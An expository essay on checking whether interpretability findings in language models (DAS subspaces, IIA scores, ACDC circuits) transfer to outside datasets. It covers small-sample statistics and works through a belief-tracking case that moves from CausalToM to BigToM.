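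If the tester keeps everything frozen, every outside pair can go into the test. Refitting requires a held-out split of the outside data, because DAS fits its directions to maximise the score the tester wants to report. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) follows this practice by calculating IIA on new intervention data. If the tester also chooses between layers or training runs, they need a third set of pairs for that choice.

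*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses all three sets. The researchers looked for the carry in two versions of a model solving four-digit arithmetic problems. They fitted subspaces to 1,024 pairs, used 256 more to choose between three training runs, then froze the chosen subspaces and tested them on another 64. The answer changed to exactly what the causal model predicted in one test pair (1.6 per cent) for one version and eight (12.5 per cent) for the other. The scores on the tuning pairs were about as low, at 3.1 and 9.4 per cent, so the failure did not come from choosing a run that happened to suit those pairs. Comparing these figures with the score on the training pairs would show whether a subspace fitted only its training pairs or failed to fit even those.

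The split should also keep all the pairs made from one story, passage or exam question on the same side, since those pairs share almost everything. Similarly, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) used half of the entities to estimate the vectors that link an entity to its attribute and tested the vectors on the other half, so none of the words in the test queries had contributed to them.

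### Three baselines

An IIA of 65 per cent could be good or bad, depending on what other interventions achieve on the same pairs.

Intervening on random subspaces of the same size, at the same layer and token, gives a baseline for the effect of size alone. This baseline matters most for large subspaces, such as the carry subspaces above, which took up just over half of the activation vector. Even a random half of a vector contains some of its information. Beating random subspaces is only weak evidence for the mechanism, though, because DAS can score well even on arbitrary labels.

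*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that several algorithms can align with a single small network, so a rival causal model is a harder baseline to beat. Researchers need to fit the rival the same way as the favoured model, including a separate search over layers and the same number of training pairs. Otherwise the favoured model may score higher only because they put more effort into fitting it.

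A subspace refitted on outside data gives a rough ceiling for the frozen one. Suppose random subspaces succeed on 10 per cent of the test pairs, the frozen subspace on 65 and the refitted one on 85. The frozen subspace covers 55 of the 75 points between the random and refitted scores, or about 73 per cent. If the refitted subspace had reached only 66 per cent, the frozen one would have lost almost nothing by moving to new data, and the remaining failures would be more likely to come from the layer, the causal model or the difficulty of the prompts. The ceiling depends on the amount of outside training data, and with very little, the refitted subspace can score below the frozen one.

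### How much 80 pairs can show

If an intervention succeeds on 80 of 80 pairs from the discovery generator, the usual standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero, which wrongly implies that the result has no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using this formula for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

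An exact interval avoids the problem. Its lower limit, L, is the success rate at which 80 successes in a row would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. Solving L⁸⁰ = 0.025 gives L = 0.955, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 95.5 to 100 per cent.

For results that are not at the extreme, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

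If the same intervention succeeds on 52 of 80 outside pairs, the success rate is 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 54 to 75 per cent.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the first interval covers only prompts from the discovery generator and the second covers only prompts like those in the outside dataset.

Both calculations assume the pairs are independent, but pairs often share a story or template. If the 80 outside pairs came from 20 stories with four pairs each, and every story succeeded or failed as a whole, the data would amount to 13 successes in 20. The Wilson interval would then be about 43 to 82 per cent, nearly twice as wide as the interval for 80 independent pairs.

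Most cases lie somewhere in between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that adjusts to the amount of agreement within each cluster:

SE² = p(1 − p)/n + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p)

Here s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the sum covers every ordered pair of distinct results from the same story. If results within a story are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. In the all-or-nothing example, the sum raises the standard error from 5.3 to 10.7 percentage points.

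A bootstrap can make the same correction for more complicated scores. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) resamples the original examples with replacement, keeping all the interventions on each example together. Allowing for shared prompts can make intervals much wider. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play games, the adjusted intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals.

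Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered formula is unreliable for small datasets, so it is usually better to add stories than to make more pairs from each story. In the extreme case of a single template, filling its slots in 80 ways gives 80 observations about words but only one about templates, so the results can't support any interval for how the mechanism would do on another template.

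### Seventy-five circuits for copying

The corresponding test for circuits is to take a circuit found on one set of prompts and run it on another set. Counting the edges that two circuits share takes less compute, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison can be misleading.

They used a copying task in which each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. They sorted words by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data and wrote prompts from four frequency bands. For a fifth, control condition, they sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. All the words were lowercase, and each band had the same mix of word lengths so that length would not be confounded with frequency.

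Bayat Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they extracted circuits in all five conditions from three fresh samples of prompts, which gave 75 circuits in total. The extraction method, ACDC, removes an edge if ablating it barely changes the output. They chose the cut-off for removing edges on the control prompts and kept it for every band, so separate tuning could not create differences between bands.

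The circuits looked different across bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap between circuits from different bands fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Overlap was only 0.013 to 0.032 higher for circuits from the same band, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on a new sample.

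The differences in edges had little effect on what the circuits did. Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one condition. Adding these to the core of edges shared by all five conditions raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, adding the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the core and the full circuit. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

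Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between bands at the last token. In the four larger models, IIA was at least 0.94 and almost the same within and between bands. For two of those models this is weak evidence, because the best layer was the final one, which has to contain the next word anyway.

Whole circuits also transferred unevenly. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1 per cent on higher-frequency prompts, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands scored only 71.7 per cent on lower-frequency ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the low-frequency circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. The circuits may well compute the same thing, but in this model replacing one with another lowers the score.

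A test that cannot detect separate mechanisms would also have found high transfer. As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network has to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, answer from a table memorised in training. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads in the later layers, and that recalling the memorised answers depended on the MLP blocks in those layers.

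When the same procedure was run on these six networks, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms at least when they are this distinct, but a pretrained model may contain subtler divisions.

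A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, also differed in structure but transferred well. Edges specific to one band helped the other bands 94 to 99 per cent as much as their own. After correction for multiple tests, only one model's circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points.

These results come from changing the vocabulary within a fixed frame, so they don't predict what happens on an outside dataset. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt, so it would count an edge as shared even if two bands used it at different positions.

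### Counting only the selected edges

The outcome of a transfer test also depends on which connections the evaluation keeps when it runs the circuit. Many evaluations keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections in the circuit.

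They applied both source-level and edge-level evaluation to the core common to all five conditions. The core's accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. These figures are for the core rather than full circuits, but they show how much unselected connections can raise a source-level score. A circuit from the discovery dataset could pass on outside data because of connections that its discoverers never included, so the edge-level score should be the main result.

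### Running each circuit on the other's data

To compare two circuits, one should run each on both datasets and report all four scores. Extracting several circuits from each dataset also helps, because it shows how much circuits from the same data differ. Low overlap between two circuits does not establish that transfer failed, although transfer did fail for many of Rai and colleagues' task variants.

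Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give an extreme example for IOI in GPT-2. They searched for one circuit, then for a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. When either circuit's edges are kept and all others are set to zero, the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one on all the prompts.

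High overlap is no better as proof of a common mechanism, since two IOI circuits can share head 9.9 and send it different signals.

When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller of their two circuits and left the rest of the network in place, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, about what guessing between two names would give, even though about 93 per cent of the larger circuit's edges remained. This gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that both circuits are valid mechanisms for the task. The 96 missing edges may have been crucial, or the larger circuit may work only when the rest of the network is inactive. A circuit that performs well in isolation on outside data therefore also needs a test in which the experimenter removes only that circuit from the intact network and checks whether the behaviour disappears on the same prompts.

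## A worked case: belief tracking from CausalToM to BigToM

Prakash and colleagues developed a causal model of belief tracking using stories they had written, then tested it on stories from a benchmark that another group had built for a different purpose. In belief tracking, the network reads a short story and answers a question about what a character believes, which may differ from what is true. Psychologists have long tested people with such stories. In the best known, Sally puts a doll in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the doll to a box, and people are asked where Sally will look for it.

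### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Each CausalToM story has two characters, two objects and two states, which are usually the contents of the objects. In Prakash and colleagues' example, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The question asks what one character believes is in one of the containers. Instructions before the story tell the network that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that it should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

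In the no-visibility setting, the story ends there, so Bob has a belief about the bottle but none about the cup. In the explicit-visibility setting, two more sentences state whether each character can observe the other's actions. If Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The dataset has one template without these sentences and three with them. Lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states fill the slots in the templates. Each experiment used 80 samples that the network answered correctly.

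The main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95 per cent of questions correctly without visibility sentences and 92 per cent with them. Most smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72 per cent without them and 31 per cent with them.

Prakash and colleagues considered existing benchmarks, but most were too hard for the networks and had no counterfactual pairs. They found only BigToM adequate in both respects, although they couldn't change one element of its stories at a time. In their example, someone opens a gate, which releases the water and causes a flood. If the gate stays closed in the counterfactual, the rest of the story makes no sense. In CausalToM, the story remains coherent if one renames Bob, replaces the beer or swaps the two sentences.

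This flexibility depends on a rigid structure. In the printed template, the first character always handles the first object and puts it in the first state. Tests on this dataset therefore can't show whether a network numbers characters, objects and states separately or gives everything in a sentence the same number.

### From ordering IDs to an answer

The causal model assumes that each character, object and drink has its own number, called an ordering ID, which gives its place among others of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second. Prakash and colleagues took the term from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, who found a subspace that carries such numbers and showed that editing it changes which attribute a network connects with an entity.

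The network then uses these numbers in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It makes two copies of a piece of reference information. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token beside some content, the payload, and places the other copy, the pointer, at a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention brings the payload to the later token. A language model processes the story before the question, and Prakash and colleagues suggest that it therefore helps the network to label content for later retrieval instead of working out every possible answer in advance.

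For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the causal model has three steps:

1. **Ordering IDs.** Carla is character 2, the cup is object 2 and the coffee is state 2.
2. **Binding lookback.** The token "beer" has the address (character 1, object 1) and the payload "state 1". The token "coffee" has the address (character 2, object 2) and the payload "state 2". The question supplies the pointer (character 2, object 2), so the last token of the prompt receives "state 2".
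3. **Answer lookback.** "State 2" now serves as a pointer. It matches an address at the token "coffee", where the payload is the word itself, and the network outputs "coffee".

If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is (character 1, object 2), which matches neither address. The expected answer is "unknown". The published pseudocode has no rule for this case, although several of the experiments depend on it.

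Visibility sentences, which say who can observe whom, add a third lookback. On this account, the network creates a reference for the visibility sentence, called a visibility ID. One copy stays at the sentence as an address, and another goes to the tokens after it, including the question, as a pointer. The payload gives the observing character access to what the observed character knows.

Prakash and colleagues speculate that this payload is the observed character's ordering ID, but two characters are too few to settle it. In one experiment they prevented the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restored the connection one layer at a time. IIA remained low even after the layers in which the sentence should have received the two characters' own numbers. The sentence therefore seems to depend on something else from the earlier text, which the experiment doesn't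 identify.

### Locating the lookbacks in CausalToM

The answer lookback predicts that, for several layers, the last token should hold the number of the answer but not the answer itself. To test this, Prakash and colleagues used an original input whose answer was "coffee", the second state. The counterfactual input reversed the order of the characters and objects and introduced new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first state. They then copied the vector at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run.

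If the vector holds "state 1", the network should output the first state in the original story, "beer". If it already holds the answer, the network should output "tea". Copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", while copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. "Beer" is not the right answer to either prompt, so the result at layers 34 to 52 is strong evidence for a pointer. Both results also held with only a fitted subspace copied.

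To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues used a counterfactual input with the same words but the opposite sentence order. They replaced the vector at each drink with the same drink's vector from the counterfactual, where it was in the other position. At layers 33 to 38, this made the network output the other drink in the original story, as expected if each drink's token carries the address and the state number. Copying only the words would have changed nothing, because they were the same in both inputs.

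They then exchanged the vectors at the characters and objects in the story. When they held the drinks' vectors fixed, the output switched to the other drink at layers 20 to 34. Without that step, the switch largely disappeared, as the causal model predicts, because the exchange then changes both the pointer and the address, which still match. This check is useful because an intervention that merely disrupted the network would not be expected to depend on the drinks' vectors in this way.

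### How GPT-4 wrote BigToM

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built BigToM to measure how well language models infer beliefs and predict actions from them. They wanted more control conditions than earlier benchmarks had and more items than researchers could easily write by hand. They also worried that models might have seen versions of the Sally story in training.

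They first listed story variables, such as the character's situation, goal and first observation, an event that changes the state of an object, and whether the character perceives that event. They then asked GPT-4 to write one sentence for each variable, using uncommon names and varied contexts. Finally, they combined the sentences in different ways to form the test items. Each of the 200 sets of sentences produced 25 conditions, for a total of 5,000 items.

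In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In the true-belief condition, Noor sees the swap, so she believes the pitcher contains almond milk. In the false-belief condition, she doesn't see it and still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. In other conditions, the model has to predict what she will do or infer her belief from what she does. Conditions also differ in whether the story states her initial belief and whether an irrelevant event replaces the swap.

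Two of the researchers checked 100 of the sets. One judged that 92 per cent followed the intended structure, and the other judged that 96 per cent did. About 3 per cent of the stories contained common-sense errors. In a separate study, participants found the items clearer than those in a crowd-sourced benchmark and at least comparable to expert-written ones.

Gandhi and colleagues counted a false-belief answer as a success only if the model also answered the true-belief version correctly. Without this rule, a model could pass every false-belief item by repeating the initial state. When the story stated the initial belief, the OpenAI model text-davinci-003 got 98 per cent of the false-belief versions right but only 27 per cent of the true-belief versions. A test of an intervention that switches a story between the two conditions needs the same rule.

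BigToM appeared two years before the causal model, but it is not completely independent of CausalToM. Prakash and colleagues built CausalToM partly because BigToM was too inflexible, and the BigToM sentence in which Noor "grabs a milk pitcher and fills it with oat milk" closely resembles the CausalToM sentence about Bob and his bottle. But BigToM's subject matter is much more varied. Its states include the weather on a mountain, the condition of saplings and the cleanliness of a camera lens, and many take several words to describe. Its characters also see, hear or fail to notice particular events, whereas CausalToM states in general terms whether one character can observe another.

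### The four experiments on BigToM

Prakash and colleagues ran four interchange interventions on BigToM, all in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and all with whole vectors.

The first experiment concerns the character named in the question. The researchers took one BigToM item as the original input and replaced its question with the question from another item. The story then contained no information about the person in the question, and the network output "unknown". The counterfactual input was the other item, unaltered. They copied the vector at the person's name in the question from the counterfactual run into the original run. The causal model predicts that this vector carries the ordering ID of the first character, which lets the binding lookback find a state. When they copied the vector at layers 9 to 28, the network output a state from the story instead of "unknown", as predicted.

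It isn't entirely clear how the network should select that state. The binding lookback requires an object as well as a character, and if the two items contain unrelated stories, the object in the borrowed question is also missing from the original story. Prakash and colleagues do not discuss this.

The second and third experiments tested the answer lookback with two completely different BigToM items. The answer was the second state, "almond milk", in the original and the first state, "thrilling plot", in the counterfactual. Copying the last token's vector from the counterfactual into the original at layers 33 to 51 changed the output to "oat milk", the first state of the original story, as the pointer hypothesis predicts. After layer 59, the output changed to "thrilling plot", as expected once the vector holds the answer itself.

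The fourth experiment paired a true-belief item with a false-belief item, using one as the original input and the other as the counterfactual. The researchers copied the vectors at the sentence about what the character perceived, at the question, or at both. They predicted that the network would then give the original story's other state, which is the wrong answer to the original question.

| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | CausalToM | BigToM |
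|---|---|---|
| Answer pointer at the last token | layers 34–52 | layers 33–51 |
| Answer payload at the last token | after layer 56 | after layer 59 |
| Visibility, copying the sentence only | layers 10–23 | up to layer 17 |
| Visibility, copying the question only | after layer 31 | after layer 26 |
| Visibility, copying both | after layer 10 | all layers |

The text and a figure caption are inconsistent about the third row for BigToM. The text gives layer 17 as the limit, while the caption describes alignment across layers. The appendix on BigToM also doesn't give the number of pairs used in each experiment, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for its results.

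The answer pointer result is the most convincing, because "oat milk", like "beer" in CausalToM, is not the right answer to either prompt. The payload result is weaker evidence, because copying the last token's whole vector in the last layers would work under any mechanism.

The visibility results are also partly unavoidable. BigToM builds both versions from the same sentences, so a matched pair can be identical except for the sentence that says whether Noor sees the swap. Copying that sentence's vectors in the earliest layers effectively gives the network the other version of the story, and copying the question's vectors in the last layers effectively copies the other version's answer. Both interventions should work in almost any network that answers the two versions correctly.

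The middle layers are more informative. On BigToM, copying only the sentence or only the question fails between about layers 18 and 26, but copying both works. CausalToM has a similar gap at layers 24 to 31. Prakash and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch, since copying only the sentence changes the address but not the pointer, and copying only the question does the reverse. That fits their hypothesis, but so does a simpler one in which the information moves directly from the sentence to the question over several layers. Partway through, only some of it would have moved, so an experimenter would again have to copy both places. The gap shows roughly when the network uses the sentence, but it is weaker evidence that the network does so through a visibility ID.

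### One named character and the old state first

Prakash and colleagues tested only one part of the binding lookback on BigToM, the pointer at the queried character's name. They did not repeat the tests on the state tokens or on the characters and objects in the story. Those tests rely on swapping two sentences, which doesn't work when the second event depends on the first. For example, a coworker can't replace the oat milk before Noor has poured it. They call the BigToM evidence preliminary.

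Even that test can't show that the copied vector means "first character". Gandhi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about one agent and assigned the goal, the observations and the belief to that agent. In every example they print, the agent appears in the first sentence and is the only named character. The vector at "Noor" might therefore mean "first character", "main character", "only named character" or merely "someone who occurs in the story". Any of these could make the network stop answering "unknown".

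To test whether the vector encodes "first" or "main", a tester would need stories that open with a named minor character who has a belief of their own. If the main character comes second in the counterfactual but first in the original, the copied vector should select the original's second character under the ordering account and its main character under the rival account. If the main character came second in both, the two accounts would predict the same selection.

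The answer pointer has a similar confound. GPT-4's sentences always give the initial state before the event that changes it, so the first state is also the old state and the second is also the new one. The belief questions that Gandhi and colleagues print also name the old state first. If the intervention prompts kept that wording, the pointer might refer to the order of the options in the question.

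If a story starts with the new state, the order of the states in the text differs from their order in time. In the following invented counterfactual, Ravi filled a pot with soup, and a waiter later emptied it and refilled it with tea, but the story mentions the tea first. The original input is the story in which Noor sees her coworker swap the milk, so its unaltered answer is "almond milk".

| Counterfactual input | Ravi's belief | Prediction if the vector holds the order of mention | Prediction if the vector holds "old" or "new" |
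|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi saw the waiter | tea (mentioned first, new) | oat milk | almond milk |
| Ravi did not see the waiter | soup (mentioned second, old) | almond milk | oat milk |

Each account predicts that the answer will change in one row and stay the same in the other, so a failed intervention couldn't match either account's predictions on both pairs. CausalToM offers some evidence for order of mention, since its two drinks are in different containers and neither replaces the other. But the network could use order of mention in one dataset and time in the other. The layer ranges wouldn't show the difference, because either variable would have to be at the last token before the network retrieves the answer.

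Noor's story poses another problem for the causal model. In CausalToM, a character and an object together identify one state, but in Noor's story the same pitcher has held both kinds of milk. The causal model can still work if we treat the coworker as the second character and link the almond milk to the coworker. Noor's own pointer then leads to oat milk, and if she sees the swap, the visibility lookback gives her access to the coworker's almond milk. A customer also appears before the coworker, so the tester has to decide which of them counts as the second character.

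In other BigToM stories, fog or a heatwave causes the change, and there is no second character to observe. The causal model needs another rule for these stories, perhaps one that selects the latest state the character has noticed. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the 200 sets by what causes the change, with examples including rainfall and power surges as well as toddlers and vandals. With labels like these, a tester could run the visibility experiment separately on stories with and without a second character. If the experiment worked equally well on both, the payload would probably be more general than an observed character's ordering ID.

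### Different subspaces at similar layers

Prakash and colleagues' evidence suggests that the causal model and its approximate layers transfer from CausalToM to BigToM, but the fitted subspaces that encode the information do not. For example, they report that the answer pointer's subspace at the last token differs significantly between the two datasets, even though they describe its content as the same state number in both. They give no measure of this difference and leave further study of it to later work.

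Their fitting method may account for some of the difference. For each experiment on CausalToM, they collected activations from 500 samples and calculated the main directions in which those activations varied. They then trained a mask on 80 pairs to select the directions that produced the predicted output, with a penalty for selecting too many, and validated it on another 80 pairs.

If the BigToM experiment followed the same procedure, the two masks selected from different sets of directions. Restaurant stories with two drinks will vary along different directions from stories about oysters, saplings and ovens. The penalty also favours a small subspace that is sufficient on the training pairs over one that contains every direction the network uses. The two fitted subspaces could therefore differ even if the network used the same direction in both datasets.

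A direct test would apply the CausalToM subspace to BigToM pairs without refitting it, and the BigToM subspace to CausalToM pairs. Prakash and colleagues report no such scores. It would also help to fit several subspaces on fresh samples of CausalToM, to see how the difference between the datasets compares with the variation within one. If the CausalToM subspace failed on BigToM but a refitted one succeeded, the network might be using different directions for the same variable, or a different variable, such as "old state" instead of "first state". More fitting on the existing BigToM pairs couldn't distinguish these explanations.

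### Two more networks and a third character

Prakash and colleagues also repeated the CausalToM experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with 80 samples per experiment. They conclude that both networks use the same mechanism. This addresses the worry that the lookbacks are peculiar to one network, particularly because Qwen is much smaller and comes from a different developer. Limited computing resources meant they copied only whole vectors, so these experiments provide no evidence about subspaces. They also used the same kind of story as before, so the results still depend on every assumption of CausalToM.

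Another extension tested stories with a third character, object and state. BigToM and the original stories have only two possible states, so a variable that means "the other one" could replace an ordering ID. That wouldn't work with three states, because there are two others. The lookbacks also appeared in Qwen's answers to these longer stories, which supports a variable with more than two values. But three is still a short list, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that retrieval by position weakens in the middle of longer lists.

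The third character would have been most useful for studying the visibility lookback, because two characters were too few to identify its payload. All three networks could answer questions about the longer stories without visibility sentences, but none could answer consistently when those sentences were included. Prakash and colleagues therefore ran the interventions only on stories without visibility sentences, and the content of the visibility payload remains unknown.

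## What success or failure on the outside dataset means

A test on outside data can end in four ways, and each supports a different conclusion. In the table, "transfers" means that the score is clearly above those of random subspaces and rival causal models. The score does not have to equal the one on the discovery dataset.

| Result on the outside data | What one can conclude | Next step |
|---|---|---|
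| The causal model and the frozen subspace both transfer | The same subspace carries the variable on both kinds of text | List what the two datasets share, and vary it |
| The causal model transfers after refitting, but the frozen subspace fails | The network has a variable with the same role here, perhaps in other directions, or a different variable that usually agrees with it | Apply each subspace to the other dataset, and find pairs on which the two variables would differ |
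| The network shows the behaviour, but the interventions fail even after refitting | The explanation does not cover these prompts, or the test is faulty | Look for the cause |
| The network fails at the behaviour | The behaviour is narrower than its description, and the mechanism remains untested | Use other data or another model |

A causal model that transfers can still be a substantial finding even if its subspace does not transfer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an explanation can hold at the level of the computation while the components that carry it out change. They cite circuit studies in which the algorithm was more stable than its components across training, tasks and model sizes. The results on CausalToM and BigToM may be another example, but the refitted subspace has to outperform one fitted to arbitrary labels.

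The last row applies only when the network fails almost completely. When Huang and colleagues put the names of Chinese poets into their IOI prompts, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 98 to 83 per cent. It fell to 71 per cent when they rewrote the prompt as a story followed by a question. Both sets still leave plenty of correct answers for testing a mechanism.

### Five causes of a failed intervention

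*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that when a hypothesis about a network's parts fails its test, researchers must improve either the hypothesis or the way they divided the network into parts. On outside data, the test may also be at fault, so it makes sense to check it first.

Badly formed pairs are the easiest cause of failure to rule out. If the network answers only 80 per cent of the counterfactual prompts correctly and the tester keeps them all, the copied vector probably holds the wrong value in the other 20 per cent. IIA is then unlikely to rise much above 80 per cent, even if the causal model is right. Labels can also be wrong, for instance if the tester counts a waiter as the first customer. Reading 20 failed pairs will usually reveal such mistakes.

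To check for misaligned tokens, the tester can copy whole vectors at every token of the relevant phrase and at the next few tokens. If the predicted answer then appears, the information was at a nearby token that the alignment didn't include. Copying so many vectors also moves other information, so this check helps find the right token but doesn't confirm the causal model.

If a model has a second mechanism that can produce the same answer, disabling the first often leaves the answer unchanged. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers disable attention heads, later components partly compensate, and by different amounts on different inputs. The same intervention could therefore change the answer on short templates but not on longer text, even though the component does the same job in both.

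Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that suggests how to detect such a backup. Neurons in both halves of a mouse's motor cortex hold information about a movement the animal is about to make. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due, so each half could evidently restore the other. The equivalent in a language model is to intervene at each suspected place separately, then at both together.

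If the causal model is wrong, the answer will often change in a regular way, but not as predicted. In the restaurant scenes, the altered network might consistently name the person that the lexical model predicts. Hu and colleagues also recommend predicting what should happen between the intervention and the output. If the last token holds a clause number, replacing that number should shift the network's attention to another clause in the later layers. If the answer changes without that shift, this would be evidence against the positional model.

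### Activations that no ordinary text produces

The fifth possible cause is that the intervention has disturbed the network in some other way. Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty. Hu and colleagues recount that temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a zebra finch's song, but a bird with permanent damage to the region recovers its song. The immediate disruption comes from the effect on other regions, so it is weak evidence about what the silenced region does.

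In a neural network, the disturbance can come from activations that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls these divergent representations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. The paper proves that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem. It also finds that three common methods, including a version of DAS, produce divergent representations in large language models.

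Divergence is often harmless because it has no effect on later layers, but a small invented network in the study shows how it can mislead. Three hidden units feed the output, which is "A" if their sum is positive. On natural inputs, either the first or the second unit is active for class A, and no unit is active for class B. The researchers added the average difference between the two classes to a B input. The network then gave "A", but only because the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input, had a value of 0.5. A tester would record a success, although the network never reaches "A" this way without the intervention.

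In an extension of the example, the patched network answers "A" when another input, the context, is below 0.75. When the context is between 0.75 and 1, it gives a third answer, "C", which the unpatched network never gives in that range. An intervention could therefore pass on a discovery dataset where the context stays below 0.75 and fail on outside data where it goes higher, even if the network's natural mechanism is the same on both.

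The study's evidence on transfer comes from small synthetic networks trained to sort vectors of 18 numbers into ten classes. Two of the numbers determined the class, and the rest were noise. The researchers fitted subspaces with ordinary DAS and with a second method that pulled each altered vector towards natural vectors with the same variable values. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the altered vectors would have to move to match the natural ones.

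Divergence was more than four times as large with DAS as with the alternative (a distance of 0.032 versus 0.007), but IIA was nearly the same (0.997 versus 0.999).

Across 30 training runs, greater divergence went with lower IIA on data unlike those used for fitting. Each extra 0.1 of divergence went with an estimated loss of 3.4 percentage points (regression coefficient −0.34), and divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA. The runs mixed three training objectives, so part of the correlation may come from the objectives. The study also didn't test patches between dissimilar texts, so we can't use these figures to predict how much a language model's IIA would fall on an outside dataset.

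The tester can vary which dataset supplies each prompt of a pair. If interventions succeed when both prompts come from the outside dataset but fail when the counterfactual comes from the discovery dataset, the mismatch between the texts is a more likely cause of the failure than an error in the causal model. The tester can also measure how far each altered vector lies from natural vectors at the same place in the network, and compare these distances between successful and failed interventions. For a suspicious vector, the tester can find its nearest natural neighbours, remove the part of the vector that lies outside the main directions in which those neighbours vary, and run the network again. If the answer changes, the removed part was affecting it.

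### Tracing a failure to one property

If a failure remains after these checks, the tester can look for its cause with prompts that combine properties of the two datasets. Suppose that the positional model scores 94 per cent on two-item lists of names and foods but only 41 per cent on restaurant scenes with four items. These scores are invented. The tester adds the properties of the scenes to the lists one at a time, then removes each property from the scenes.

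| Property of the scenes | IIA when added to the lists | IIA when removed from the scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Names of several tokens | 93% | 43% |
| Varied verbs | 94% | 42% |
| Asides between the items | 92% | 66% |
| Four items instead of two | 70% | 85% |

The number of items matters in both columns. Adding asides to a list of two barely changes the score, but removing them from the scenes raises it by 25 points. Asides therefore lower the score mainly in combination with something else, probably the larger number of items. A tester who modified only the lists would have missed this.

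The tester might now revise the causal model so that it uses position for the first and last items and a pointer to the person for those in between. The revised model will probably do better on the scenes, because the scenes prompted the revision. A revision can also seem better by chance. If the tester tries ten revisions on 80 pairs each, and each revision has a true success rate of 50 per cent, the best will score about 59 per cent on average, assuming the results are independent.

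Setting aside half of the scenes at the start would protect against this sort of luck. But the reserved scenes have the same genre, layout and question format as those that inspired the revision, so the new model may depend on any of these. It needs to be tested on a third dataset that comes from another source and was not used in the earlier tests.

### What a success is worth

A success on outside data, like a high IIA on the discovery dataset, is evidence only against rival explanations under which failure was likely. Suppose a tester thinks a mechanism is equally likely to be general or to depend on some property of the discovery prompts. If the outside data lack this property, a general mechanism might pass with probability 0.9 and a dependent one with probability 0.3. A pass then raises the odds that the mechanism is general from 1:1 to 3:1. If the outside data share the property, both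 would pass with probability 0.9, and a pass leaves the odds at 1:1.

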